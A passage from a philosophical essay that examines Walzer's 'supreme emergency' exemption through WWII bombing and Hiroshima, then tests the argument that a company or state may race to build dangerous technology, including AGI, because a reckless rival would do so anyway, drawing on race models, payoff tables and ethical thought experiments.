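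By that standard the evidence of 1941 was damaging. The Butt Report, a study of the bombers' accuracy, found that about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all aircraft sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The government could have suspended the offensive, but it chose targets too large to miss. After a directive of February 1942 the aiming points were "the built-up areas, not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then calculated that raids on working-class housing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, a figure that other scientists sharply disputed. Walzer at least credits this policy with candour. With such poor accuracy, it would have been dishonest to call a factory the target and the destruction of the streets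 around it a side effect, because the factory was more likely to survive than the streets.

The air force's earlier preferences bear on whether Britain really had no alternative. Bellamy points out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that its leaders had favoured such attacks for two decades. In 1918 the chief of the air staff, Frederick Sykes, recommended bombing crowded industrial centres to break the workers' morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the force through the 1920s, said that the army aimed to defeat the enemy army, while "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". A younger officer, John Slessor, lectured in the early 1930s on using bombers against supply lines, communications and headquarters. Bellamy argues that ministers would have had more options in 1940 if Slessor's view had prevailed.

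This exposes a gap in the third condition. An institution that has spent twenty years preparing mainly for the forbidden act will have little else available in a crisis, so a judge should ask who removed the alternatives and when. None of this quite refutes the wager, because ministers still have to choose among the aircraft and crews they have, whoever is to blame for the lack of others.

Walzer ends the emergency in the summer of 1942, and his best evidence is a statement Churchill made that July. Churchill recalled that when Britain fought alone, it had planned to win by shattering Germany with bombing. Since then, he said, the Russian army's successes and America's entry into the war had "rendered other possibilities open". If so, the third condition no longer held, and the permission lapsed although the war was far from won. John Rawls, who adopted Walzer's exemption in *The Law of Peoples*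 (1999), was less definite about the date. He thought it lasted at least until the Soviet Union repelled the first German assault in 1941, and arguably until the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. Two philosophers who accept the exemption and have the whole record available still leave its end date uncertain by more than a year, so a war cabinet is unlikely to recognize when its permission ends.

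Bomber Command dropped about nine-tenths of its wartime bomb tonnage after the end of 1942. Some of the later bombs fell on railways, oil plants and other military targets, so tonnage overstates the growth in attacks on cities, but the deaths followed the same pattern. Walzer estimates that the terror bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured 780,000. He holds that the great majority of the civilians died after the emergency had passed. The raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 killed well over 30,000 people. The attack on Dresden in February 1945, when Germany had all but lost, killed about 25,000 by modern estimates, far fewer than the 100,000 Walzer gives.

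The justification had changed in the meantime. Churchill refused to "cast aside our original thought", and Arthur Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command early in 1942, argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer holds that neither an earlier victory nor fewer deaths overall can justify killing civilians. Harris's argument was also doubtful on its own terms, since many experts came to think that concentrating on targets such as oil refineries would have ended the war sooner.

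Britain also became able to destroy German cities on a large scale too late for the emergency that had justified bombing them. In 1940 and 1941, when the danger was greatest, Bomber Command had too few aircraft, and navigated too poorly, to destroy many cities. By the time it could, Britain had allies who could defeat Germany on land. Bellamy adds that Britain was saved in those early years by the German air force's failure to win control of the skies over it, and that bombing German cities would not have weakened an invading army. He also notes that German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942. Production might have grown faster without the raids, so the figure does not show that they achieved nothing. But an override that needs years to take effect is poorly suited to an imminent danger, and those years may leave time for an alternative.

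### Why Hiroshima fails the tests

American bombers followed the British precedent in Japan, where a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed an estimated 100,000 people. Defenders of the atomic attacks that August say the bombs spared both sides an invasion. President Truman's advisers expected an invasion to cause up to a million more American casualties, and capturing one island, Okinawa, had just caused nearly 80,000.

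Walzer took this argument seriously but rejected it because of its form. Britain's claim in 1940 was that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. America's claim was in effect "if we don't do x, we will do y", because the United States itself was planning the invasion and further firebombing that the atomic bombs might make unnecessary. Those plans followed from its demand for unconditional surrender. Walzer thought Japan's "more ordinary sort of military expansion" did not warrant that demand, and that the United States owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation first.

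The contrast is less clear than Walzer made it. Japanese armies were still fighting in China, so a quick surrender would also have stopped some killing that America could not end by changing its own plans. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose criticisms Primoratz reviews, also doubts that Japan's systematic, large-scale atrocities were so much less grave than those of the Nazis. Even so, harm that would come from a claimant's own plans should not count towards an emergency, just as dangers that people have created themselves should not. For instance, a claimant who fears a race with a reckless rival may be contributing to that danger by racing too.

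### Whose survival counts

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked why only states should have this exemption. Some insurgent movements also speak for political communities. And if the argument is based on how much people depend on an institution, he saw no obvious reason to refuse the exemption to a huge corporation that supports many livelihoods. Each extension makes the exemption less rare, and it appealed mostly because it was rare. Coady concluded that nobody should have it.

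Primoratz agrees that Walzer favoured states, but keeps an exemption for peoples. He limits it to the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. Losing political independence does not qualify, because a state may deserve to disappear and its loss is not the end of everything decent. Even enslavement does not qualify, since the enslaved may one day go free. On his account, a corporation has no claim of its own, because it does not provide the framework for a whole way of life. A company that says it must act before a rival therefore cannot appeal to its own survival. It has to appeal to a danger to everyone else and explain why it may decide for them.

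Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, makes a related charge that Walzer is inconsistent. Walzer condemned all terrorism, yet the British raids before 1942 were terrorism in his sense of the word, since they were deliberate attacks on civilians for a political end. Primoratz reports that in a later edition of an essay on terrorism, Walzer conceded that it might be justified for a group facing genocide, but denied that any recent terrorists had been in that position. This concession makes his position consistent, but it allows the kind of extension Coady feared.

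### Does the doctrine rest on a principle?

Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, uses an imaginary case to explain Daniel Statman's argument against the basis of Walzer's exemption. A large aggressor is about to exterminate a small, decent community, which can save itself only with a weapon that would kill more innocent people than the community contains. Walzer's doctrine appears to permit using the weapon. If so, the exemption cannot rest on choosing the lesser evil, at least when we measure evil in lives.

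Self-defence looks more promising, because it allows a person to kill ten murderous attackers to save one life. But Statman pointed out that a German child or street cleaner was not responsible for the Nazi threat, and that self-defence does not permit killing people merely because they belong to the same nation as the attackers. He found no other basis for the exemption. Benbaji replies that extermination is worse than the same number of ordinary killings, because the killers act on the belief that their victims have no moral worth. Preventing it might therefore outweigh a larger number of deaths.

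The reply suits Nazism, but it gives little support to the reckless-rival argument. A reckless actor endangers people without denying that they matter. Benbaji's extra weight would not apply to the harm such an actor does, so anyone making the argument would have to go back to counting lives and meet the thresholds discussed earlier.

Christopher Toner suggested another reading, in which the doctrine permits suspending one moral rule when keeping it would help destroy the whole institution of morality. Walzer's 1988 essay supports this reading, since he writes there of the destruction of the moral world. Primoratz finds the idea unintelligible, because people went on making moral choices even in Nazi and Soviet camps. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer without such a unifying principle. He argues that the exemption is narrow, and that it fits Walzer's belief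 in several independent sources of value and his doubt that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions. His argument answers the charge of contradiction but gives a leader little help in deciding which value should prevail in a given case.

Brian Orend gave up the claim that the override is ever right. He holds that killing enemy civilians is wrong, and so is letting one's own be massacred. A country in that position will fight to survive regardless, and others may excuse it as acting under extreme duress. He added practical rules, including that a government should announce what it intends to do and appeal to other countries for help. Primoratz objects that the duress is imaginary. Cabinets and their committees discussed the bombing of Germany at length, and a minister overcome by terror would have been excused from the meeting. Colaner, in *How Just War Theory May Survive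 Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, fears that Orend's view concedes too much to people who say that war is hell and has no rules, since it leaves only prudence to guide the decision. Orend's requirements of announcement and appeal are still worth keeping, because either may reveal another way out, and an actor who refuses both has not shown that none exists.

### Can a ban on intentional killing do the same work?

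Bellamy would keep an absolute ban on aiming at civilians but relax other limits in a supreme emergency. Pilots could fly higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, although more of their bombs would miss, and commanders could send more aircraft to compensate for the misses. More civilians would die, but only as a foreseen side effect of attacks on important military targets.

Neu (2014) argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders are already in a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something they know will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. If he is right, every justified war is such an emergency. Bellamy thinks fewer civilians would probably die under his rule, because it excludes the fire-bombing of city centres and the cycle of revenge that follows, but he admits that he cannot prove this.

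The dispute also matters outside war. Someone who rushes to release a dangerous technology before a rival does usually intends no deaths but accepts a risk of them. Bellamy's ban would not apply to this person, so the only requirement left would be that the good outweigh the harm. Neu's argument implies that the person still owes a full justification to everyone at risk.

### Whether the enemy may invoke it too

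Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether the doctrine is neutral, so that our enemies could use it too. Bellamy thinks they could at least try. Serbian leaders in the 1990s, for example, could have defended their attacks on civilians by arguing that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to the massacre and expulsion of Serbs. He finds this argument implausible, but the doctrine allows them to make it. Nathanson's example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which many Americans felt that their civilization was in danger, while Osama bin Laden's supporters probably felt that the United States endangered theirs.

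A claim of emergency may be false. If the test is whether a people really faces extermination, sincerely believing that it does is not enough to permit an exception. This is a good reply for a historian or a court, but it restrains nobody during a war, when each side judges its own case.

A true claim by the guilty side is harder to dismiss. Suppose an aggressor is losing, and the armies closing in on it mean to massacre its people. Walzer insisted that ordinary citizens do not lose their rights through their government's crimes, so these people's survival should count for as much as anyone's. If their leaders could end the danger by surrendering, as they usually could, they fail the third condition. If surrender would not stop the massacre, it is hard to see how Walzer could deny them the permission he gave Britain. Each side might then be permitted to attack the other's civilians, though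 neither would be if the other had held back.

Waldron's own interpretation eases the problem. He reads Walzer as reflecting on what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes rise so high that the conditions for restraint in war break down, not as proposing a change to the laws of war. If he is right, a supreme emergency does not give an actor a right that the other side must respect, and the intended victims may resist. But an actor who accepts this reading can cite the doctrine to others only to explain why it broke a rule that still binds it, not as a licence to break the rule.

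### Dangers without an enemy, and dangers that have not begun

Walzer's tests do not require an enemy. A plague or an asteroid can be imminent, can destroy a whole community, and can leave no permitted way out. Whether the exemption covers such cases depends on its basis. If the exemption rests on self-defence, it does not cover them. In an example Benbaji gives when setting out Statman's argument, the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. If the exemption rests on the special value of communities, it covers natural disasters but gives strange results. A small nation would be allowed to save itself by an act that killed far more people scattered across many larger nations, since none of those nations would perish.

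A reckless rival is a threat somewhere between an invading army and an asteroid, because someone is responsible for the danger but perhaps nobody wants the harm. The people harmed by an override are usually bystanders, as the Norwegians were in 1940. A just cause gives the claimant no more right to endanger them than it gave Churchill.

Timing is a further difficulty. By the summer of 1940 Germany had already conquered much of Europe, so nobody needed to predict whether it would attack. A claim about a rival's future act depends on a prediction, and Bellamy takes Walzer's condition of imminence to exclude the mere fear of future danger. Walzer similarly wrote in a 2006 preface on the invasion of Iraq that leaders who use military force should respond to the evil that others are doing, not the evil they are capable of doing. He was discussing when a country may start a war, but attacking innocent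 people should hardly be easier to justify. He did support firm measures against a regime with a record of aggression, such as the embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones imposed on Iraq after 1991. A claimant who fears a rival should likewise be able to say what it has tried short of breaking its own restraint.

A strict imminence requirement can nevertheless delay action until it is too late. If a careless laboratory is about to release a virus that nobody could recall, the last chance to prevent the harm comes before the release. It seems better to ask whether overriding the restraint is the only thing that would work, and whether it would stop working if delayed. Waiting normally helps because evidence accumulates and alternatives appear, so a claimant who refuses to wait must show what harm the delay would do. Churchill's Norwegian plan fails this test too, since he could not show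 that Britain would be lost unless it mined the coast that winter.

The permission also has to end when the danger does. The history of the bombing suggests that the actor should decide in advance what evidence would end the permission, and let someone else watch for that evidence. This safeguard works only if the actor can still stop. Britain could have called off its raids on cities in 1942, but a laboratory that releases a dangerous technology to get ahead of a competitor cannot take it back on learning that the competitor was years behind.

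## Whether a more reckless actor would act anyway, and whether acting first helps

A laboratory that releases a dangerous technology because it wrongly believes a competitor is about to do so has got one fact wrong. The reckless-rival argument leaves room for at least four such mistakes, because on the prevention reading it needs four premises:

- The rival will act if we hold back.
- The rival's act would be more dangerous than ours.
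- Our acting first will forestall the rival.
- If it doesn't, it will at least not make the rival faster or more careless.

In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman did not explain why Google would stop developing AI once someone else had succeeded, or how Google would respond to a new competitor in the meantime.

### What the premises must add up to

The earlier inequality for the prevention reading left out any effect that going first might have on the rival's speed or care. A fuller version needs a fresh set of letters. Let *q* be the probability that the rival acts if we hold back, and *w* the probability that its act then causes a catastrophe. Holding back carries a risk of *qw*. Let *u* be the probability that our own act causes the catastrophe, and *s* the probability that going first forestalls the rival. A rival we fail to forestall may behave differently because we went first, so *q*′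 and *w*′ stand for the values after we act. Acting first then carries a risk of

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)*q*′*w*′.

The first term is the chance that we cause the catastrophe ourselves. The rest is the chance that we don't cause it but fail to stop the rival, who then does.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much the last two premises matter. In both, the rival has an even chance of acting (*q* = 0.5) and a one in five chance of causing disaster if it acts (*w* = 0.2), so holding back carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. Our own act has a 5 per cent chance of causing disaster (*u* = 0.05), a quarter of the risk from the rival's act.

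- Optimistic illustration: going first nearly always works (*s* = 0.9) and the rival doesn't react. The risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 6 per cent.
- Pessimistic illustration: going first works less than half the time (*s* = 0.4), and a rival we fail to stop becomes likelier to act (*q*′ = 0.8) and less careful (*w*′ = 0.25). The risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25, or about 16 per cent.

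We are equally careful in both cases and face the same rival at the start, so a claimant who proves only that the rival is four times as dangerous has not shown which case applies. The chance of forestalling the rival matters most here. If acting first nearly always forestalls the rival, the same reaction from the rival raises the risk only to about 7 per cent. If acting first succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the risk is slightly above 10 per cent even without a reaction.

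With these numbers, if the rival does not react, going first must forestall it at least 47 per cent of the time to reduce the risk. If the rival does react, the threshold rises to at least 74 per cent. Going first can reduce the risk only if *u* is smaller than *qw*. An actor twice as careful as this rival, with *u* at 0.1, would gain nothing by going first even if it were certain to stop the rival, because the rival might never have acted. The formula also assumes there is only one rival. If there are five and we have an independent 90 per cent chance of forestalling each, our chance of forestalling them all is only 59 per cent.

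In the optimistic illustration, going first removes about nine percentage points of the rival's risk and adds five of our own. That would satisfy a consequentialist, but hardly a threshold deontologist, who permits doing harm only to avert a much greater harm. If the harm averted had to be fifty times the harm done, our own act could carry a risk of no more than about 0.2 per cent.

### Would the rival act, and would it be worse?

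People choosing a career face a milder version of this question. The careers charity 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea of replaceability, which is that taking a job makes less difference than it seems to, because someone else would do it if you turned it down. But in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity warned that concluding from this that you would have little impact requires a much more detailed analysis. It suggested asking the employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. A company worried about a competitor could similarly ask what the competitor would do if the company held back. The competitor might lie, but a company that has never asked is relying on a guess.

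Even a correct guess about who would step in may not show whether acting first helps. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticises the simple comparison between a person and their replacement, because the replacement leaves another post, which a third person fills, and so on. George, for example, is a chemist whose colleague wants him to take a weapons job so that a zealot will not get it. If George accepts, the zealot still needs work and may find it in another weapons laboratory. George would then have kept him out of only one laboratory, and to know whether weapons research had slowed, we would need to follow the chain further than George's colleague did.

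Defenders of arms sales often establish only that another supplier exists. In 2014 it emerged that police in Hong Kong had used British-made tear gas on unarmed pro-democracy protesters. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, replied that the gas was widely available and "They could buy CS gas from the US", according to The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*. Hammond did not show that the police would have bought it elsewhere, or that the Americans would have sold it. The philosopher James Christensen recounts in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* that Prince Charles allegedly made the stronger claim that someone else would sell arms if Britain didn't, when defending his attendance at an arms fair in Dubai.

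British politicians have also claimed to be the better supplier. Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, describes their defence of selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its indiscriminate bombing of Yemen. They argued that the sales gave Britain influence, which it used to encourage the Saudis to obey humanitarian law, and that other suppliers would use theirs less benignly. They were at least claiming that having Britain as the supplier made a difference, which evidence could support or refute. It would help to know which targets the Saudis spared because Britain asked them to, and whether Britain ever threatened to stop selling, since a supplier that will sell whatever happens has little influence.

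The rival's character matters only if it affects the outcome. George's competitor is more zealous, but his zeal does harm only if it speeds up the research. Likewise, a company may be secretive, greedy or run by unpleasant people without being more likely to cause a catastrophe. Governments have also often misjudged what their enemies were building, so a confident description of the rival deserves little weight without evidence.

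### How a race makes careful teams careless

The formula treats our own risk as fixed, but it may depend on the competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen in a small mathematical model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Every team would like to succeed safely and takes risks only because another team might win.

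Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *z* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *z*, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

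Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *ze* to the team, because the winner's AI works with probability *z* either way, and the team loses *e* if that AI belongs to someone else. The gain from cutting safety is therefore *εze*/*μ*. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, and now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster. That cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

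*z* = *μ*/(*en*).

With *n* teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. When *μ* and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity falls to one half, the chance drops to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

An actor who enters such a race to be the careful one adds a team, which gives every team more reason to cut corners. That includes the newcomer, despite its good intentions, because the other teams also wanted to succeed safely. A company's record of caution before it joined a race is therefore weak evidence of how cautious it will be near the finish. Its argument for joining can also add to the danger, because claiming that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe means claiming that *e* is high, and staff who believe this have a reason to accept more risk.

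Information also increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrow. With *μ* and *e* at 1, both cases give a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five, which is worse than when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that last case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies that publish test scores with each new model are closer to the case where everyone knows everyone's capability.

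This makes an emergency claim hard to judge. Good evidence that a rival is close behind supports the claim that the rival will act, but in the model it also makes the leader careless.

Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. At an enmity of one half and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent with two teams and 72 per cent with five. At *μ* = 5, it is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this version and a weak team seldom beats four others. A newcomer might therefore have an honest case for joining, but only where the danger was already small, so the case would give little support to a claim of emergency.

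The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It assumes that there is a single winner, that enmity is the same between every pair of teams, and that a team can always gain speed by reducing safety. Teams in the model cannot learn to make AI safer as they go or agree to slow down. Still, the model shows that an actor cannot assume its own risk will stay the same once it begins to race.

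### The case for racing to AGI

The most prominent current use of the reckless-rival argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Advocates of racing believe that AGI could be built soon, and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. They also think that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing for it or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the subject reportedly influenced Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Also in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The US government's 2025 AI plan called it imperative that the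 United States and its allies win the race.

In response to the worry about safety, advocates also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety work, because the best way to learn how to align AI (make it act as its designers intend) is to study advanced systems and use them as researchers. They add that aligned AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so there are benefits to getting it early, and that even a short lead could become enormous if AI begins to improve itself.

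Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both do better if neither races than if both do. They then revise two of the payoffs.

| What happens | Our payoff, according to advocates of racing | Our payoff, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only we race | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
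| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because aligning AGI would remove only one of its dangers. A controlled AGI could still serve a tyrant or provoke a preventive war by states that fear domination. Societies could also gradually hand over power to AI systems, or break down under a series of disruptions. Racing also undermines the safety research its advocates rely on. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from the systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping when it finds one.

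Winning may bring less than advocates expect, which reduces the benefit of racing alone. Domination may require a very long lead, and a rival can shorten any lead by stealing the leader's model or training its own on that model's outputs. The rival could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres. A sudden burst of self-improvement might provide the lead, but it would make the AI harder for anyone to control, and a state that lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others.

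Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs, racing does better than holding back if the rival races, and equally well if the rival holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is correct in the strict sense, but a state that took the rival's choice as fixed would still have no reason to hold back. The case against racing therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

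We can calculate how strong that effect must be. Suppose the rival is certain to race if we do. Under the revised payoffs, racing then gives us 1, while holding back gives us 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races. Holding back is therefore better on average if the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. Under the advocates' own payoffs, that chance must be below one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant their numbers to show only an order of preference, so the exact fractions are unreliable. Still, the comparison shows that even someone who accepts every payoff in the case for racing needs to know how the rival will respond.

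They give two reasons to expect a response. A state that races signals to its rival that domination is at stake, and it makes the rival less likely to believe that both could refrain. Glover called such effects spirals, in which each person's act changes how many others do the same, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Williams gave a sharper version in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973). He argued that a utilitarian must always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this will raise the stakes, and the utilitarian must then go further than the opponent. Each step looks justified, but together they are disastrous. Williams thought that people could limit such conflicts only if they were firmly disposed not to pre-empt, even when holding back might turn out badly.

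Whether the rival is already racing is a separate factual question. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI had begun. Their reasons were that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many leading models. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no public evidence that China was pursuing such a race. A judge would have to check whether all this is still true before relying on it.

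They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. This is a large concession, since anyone claiming an emergency describes that situation. They reply that no actor is certain to race, so a claimant has to show that nothing it could do, including offering to hold back together, would change the rival's mind. They also set aside the possibility that a race might end in human extinction, which could be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both sides race falls below zero, and the best response to a determined racer is to stay out. The answer therefore depends heavily on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

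### Most technologies are not races

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that going first usually makes a lasting difference. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he asks who won the races to develop electricity, cars and computers. A few inventors grew rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander, writing before GPT-5, thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has slightly worse AI rather than none. If he is right, going first has little chance of forestalling anyone, and *s* is close to zero.

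The exception is an AI that crosses some threshold and then improves itself almost without limit overnight, in which case it would matter who got there first. But Alexander points out that nobody would have time to correct such an AI between one version and the next, so this is also the case in which an unsafe design is most likely to be fatal. He accuses advocates of racing of treating AI as an ordinary technology when someone asks about safety, but as a decisive weapon when someone proposes a delay.

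The dilemma works against anyone who argues like that, but it leaves out a case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that AI could improve gradually and still give a large advantage to a country that stayed well ahead for several years. Such a lead would not depend on crossing a single threshold, and the leader would have time to correct its mistakes. Alexander was also sceptical of runaway self-improvement because computing power is scarce, but that reason for doubt becomes weaker as AI systems do more of the AI research.

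He does accept one good reason to race. If somebody worked out how to align AI, we would want people who used the method to get ahead of those who didn't care, though he would still prefer everyone to adopt it. This suggests a simple check on a company that says it must go first because it is safer. The company could offer its safety method to the rival. If the rival accepts, the company has reduced *w* without breaking its restraint, and if the rival refuses, the company has better evidence that the rival is reckless.

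### When someone else really would have done it

Suppose the claimant is right about the rival. Williams devised a second case, simpler than George's, to ask what this would justify. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent people as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the captain will free the others. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The prisoners beg Jim to accept.

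In this case the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and nineteen others live because Jim acts. Even Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, as MacAskill (2014) points out in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Williams objected to how quickly a utilitarian reaches that answer. Utilitarianism implies what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. He thought this ignored Pedro's role. If Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, and he and Pedro would still be the ones who killed the prisoners.

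By the same reasoning, a reckless rival remains responsible for its recklessness, but the actor who goes first is also responsible for what it does. A company that says its competitor has left it no choice is using the captain's excuse for its own act.

Williams found refusal easier to defend in George's case. George has built his life partly around opposing chemical weapons, and it seemed absurd to Williams to ask him to set that commitment aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results. MacAskill, whose paper defends taking morally controversial jobs to give the money away, replies that some commitments rest on a mistake. If someone opposes oil companies only because they damage the climate, and could reduce the damage by working for one, then integrity requires changing the commitment. This reply works for people who care only about results, but not for George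 if he opposes making chemical weapons himself.

Glover thought that this kind of refusal could be self-indulgent. He called the principle behind it the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thought that a person who follows the principle keeps their own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it. He suspected that we confuse judging acts with judging characters. If Jim could not bring himself to shoot, we might admire the revulsion that stopped him and still think he chose wrongly. We would admire him much less if he explained that he had read an article by Williams and had to preserve his integrity, even though it meant the deaths of nineteen people he could have saved.

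Glover was equally critical of people who excuse a harmful act because its effect is too small to notice. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. They begin to have moral doubts, so the next week each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch. Similarly, an AI company that speeds up a race slightly, along with many others, cannot treat its share of the harm as zero.

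A consequentialist can also point out that refusing may change what others do. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A public refusal may lower *q* in the formula, especially if others watch the person or company refusing. Glover conceded that the effect may be negligible for an obscure scientist.

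MacAskill's strongest example in favour of taking part is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that supplied the German army, deliberately kept them inefficient, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Almost everyone admires him for it, so working inside a harmful enterprise can be right when it makes that enterprise less harmful. But Schindler could see whom he was saving and how little his factories produced, while someone who acts first to pre-empt a rival may never learn whether it worked.

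MacAskill adds that taking someone else's place can change who gets hurt. If everyone affected is at least as well off, nobody has grounds to object. If acting harms people who would otherwise have been spared, the actor must show that the total harm is smaller or that the good is far greater. This stricter test usually applies to releasing a dangerous technology early, because an early release will often put different people at risk, and at a different time.

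The actor may also change. George is better than the zealot only as long as he works slowly, and Glover warned that a person who constantly deceives others at work may find it hard not to do so elsewhere. MacAskill sees a similar danger of corruption by wealthy colleagues. He suggests that people who take lucrative jobs in order to give should bind themselves by announcing their intentions publicly, or even by signing a legal deed.

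Some philosophers hold that we are responsible for any wrong we take part in, even if it would have happened without us. Others think causes matter, including some who are not consequentialists. *Complicity and Causality*, by the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), argues that people are complicit in a wrong only if they make a causal difference to it. This argument doesn't help a company that breaks its own restraint to release a dangerous model first, because complicity concerns people who contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, and the company commits the act itself.

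Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* argues that arming an oppressive regime can do its victims an "expressed harm". The material harm may be much the same whichever government sells the weapons, but expressed harms accumulate instead of replacing each other. If he is right, a government that refuses to sell can leave the victims better off even though the regime still gets its weapons. Christensen intends this to be an argument that a consequentialist can accept.

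The excuse that someone else would have done it is weakest where the danger is only a probability. The man Jim shoots would certainly have died anyway. In the optimistic illustration, going first reduces the risk from 10 per cent to 6, but about five of those six points come from our own act. If a catastrophe follows, we will most probably have caused it. Unless the two risks are connected, the rival would have had only a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if we had held back. Going first might still have been the right decision given what we knew, but we could not honestly tell the victims that the catastrophe would have happened anyway.

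## What follows if everyone may claim the exception

A claimant who is right about the danger, the timing and the rival may still be relying on a permission that would do great harm if others used it. Anyone who says that an emergency lets them break a restraint implies that others in the same position may break it too. Some of those others, probably including the reckless rival, will be biased or badly informed. Waldron raises one form of this problem by asking whether an enemy may invoke supreme emergency, but it also arises among people who all mean well.

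### Hooker's rule for preventing disaster

Rule consequentialists judge an act by first judging the rule that would permit it. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of the view, holds that the best code of rules is the one that would have the highest expected value, with some priority for the worst off, if the overwhelming majority of each new generation grew up accepting it. He counts the acts that the rules lead to, the burden of teaching the rules, and the effect on people of knowing what others accept.

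Such a code would prohibit violence, theft and promise-breaking, but not absolutely. In Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, someone can reach a nuclear power plant in time to prevent a disaster only by taking Hooker's car without permission. Hooker thinks the best code would allow this, because it would include a rule telling people to break other rules when necessary to prevent disaster.

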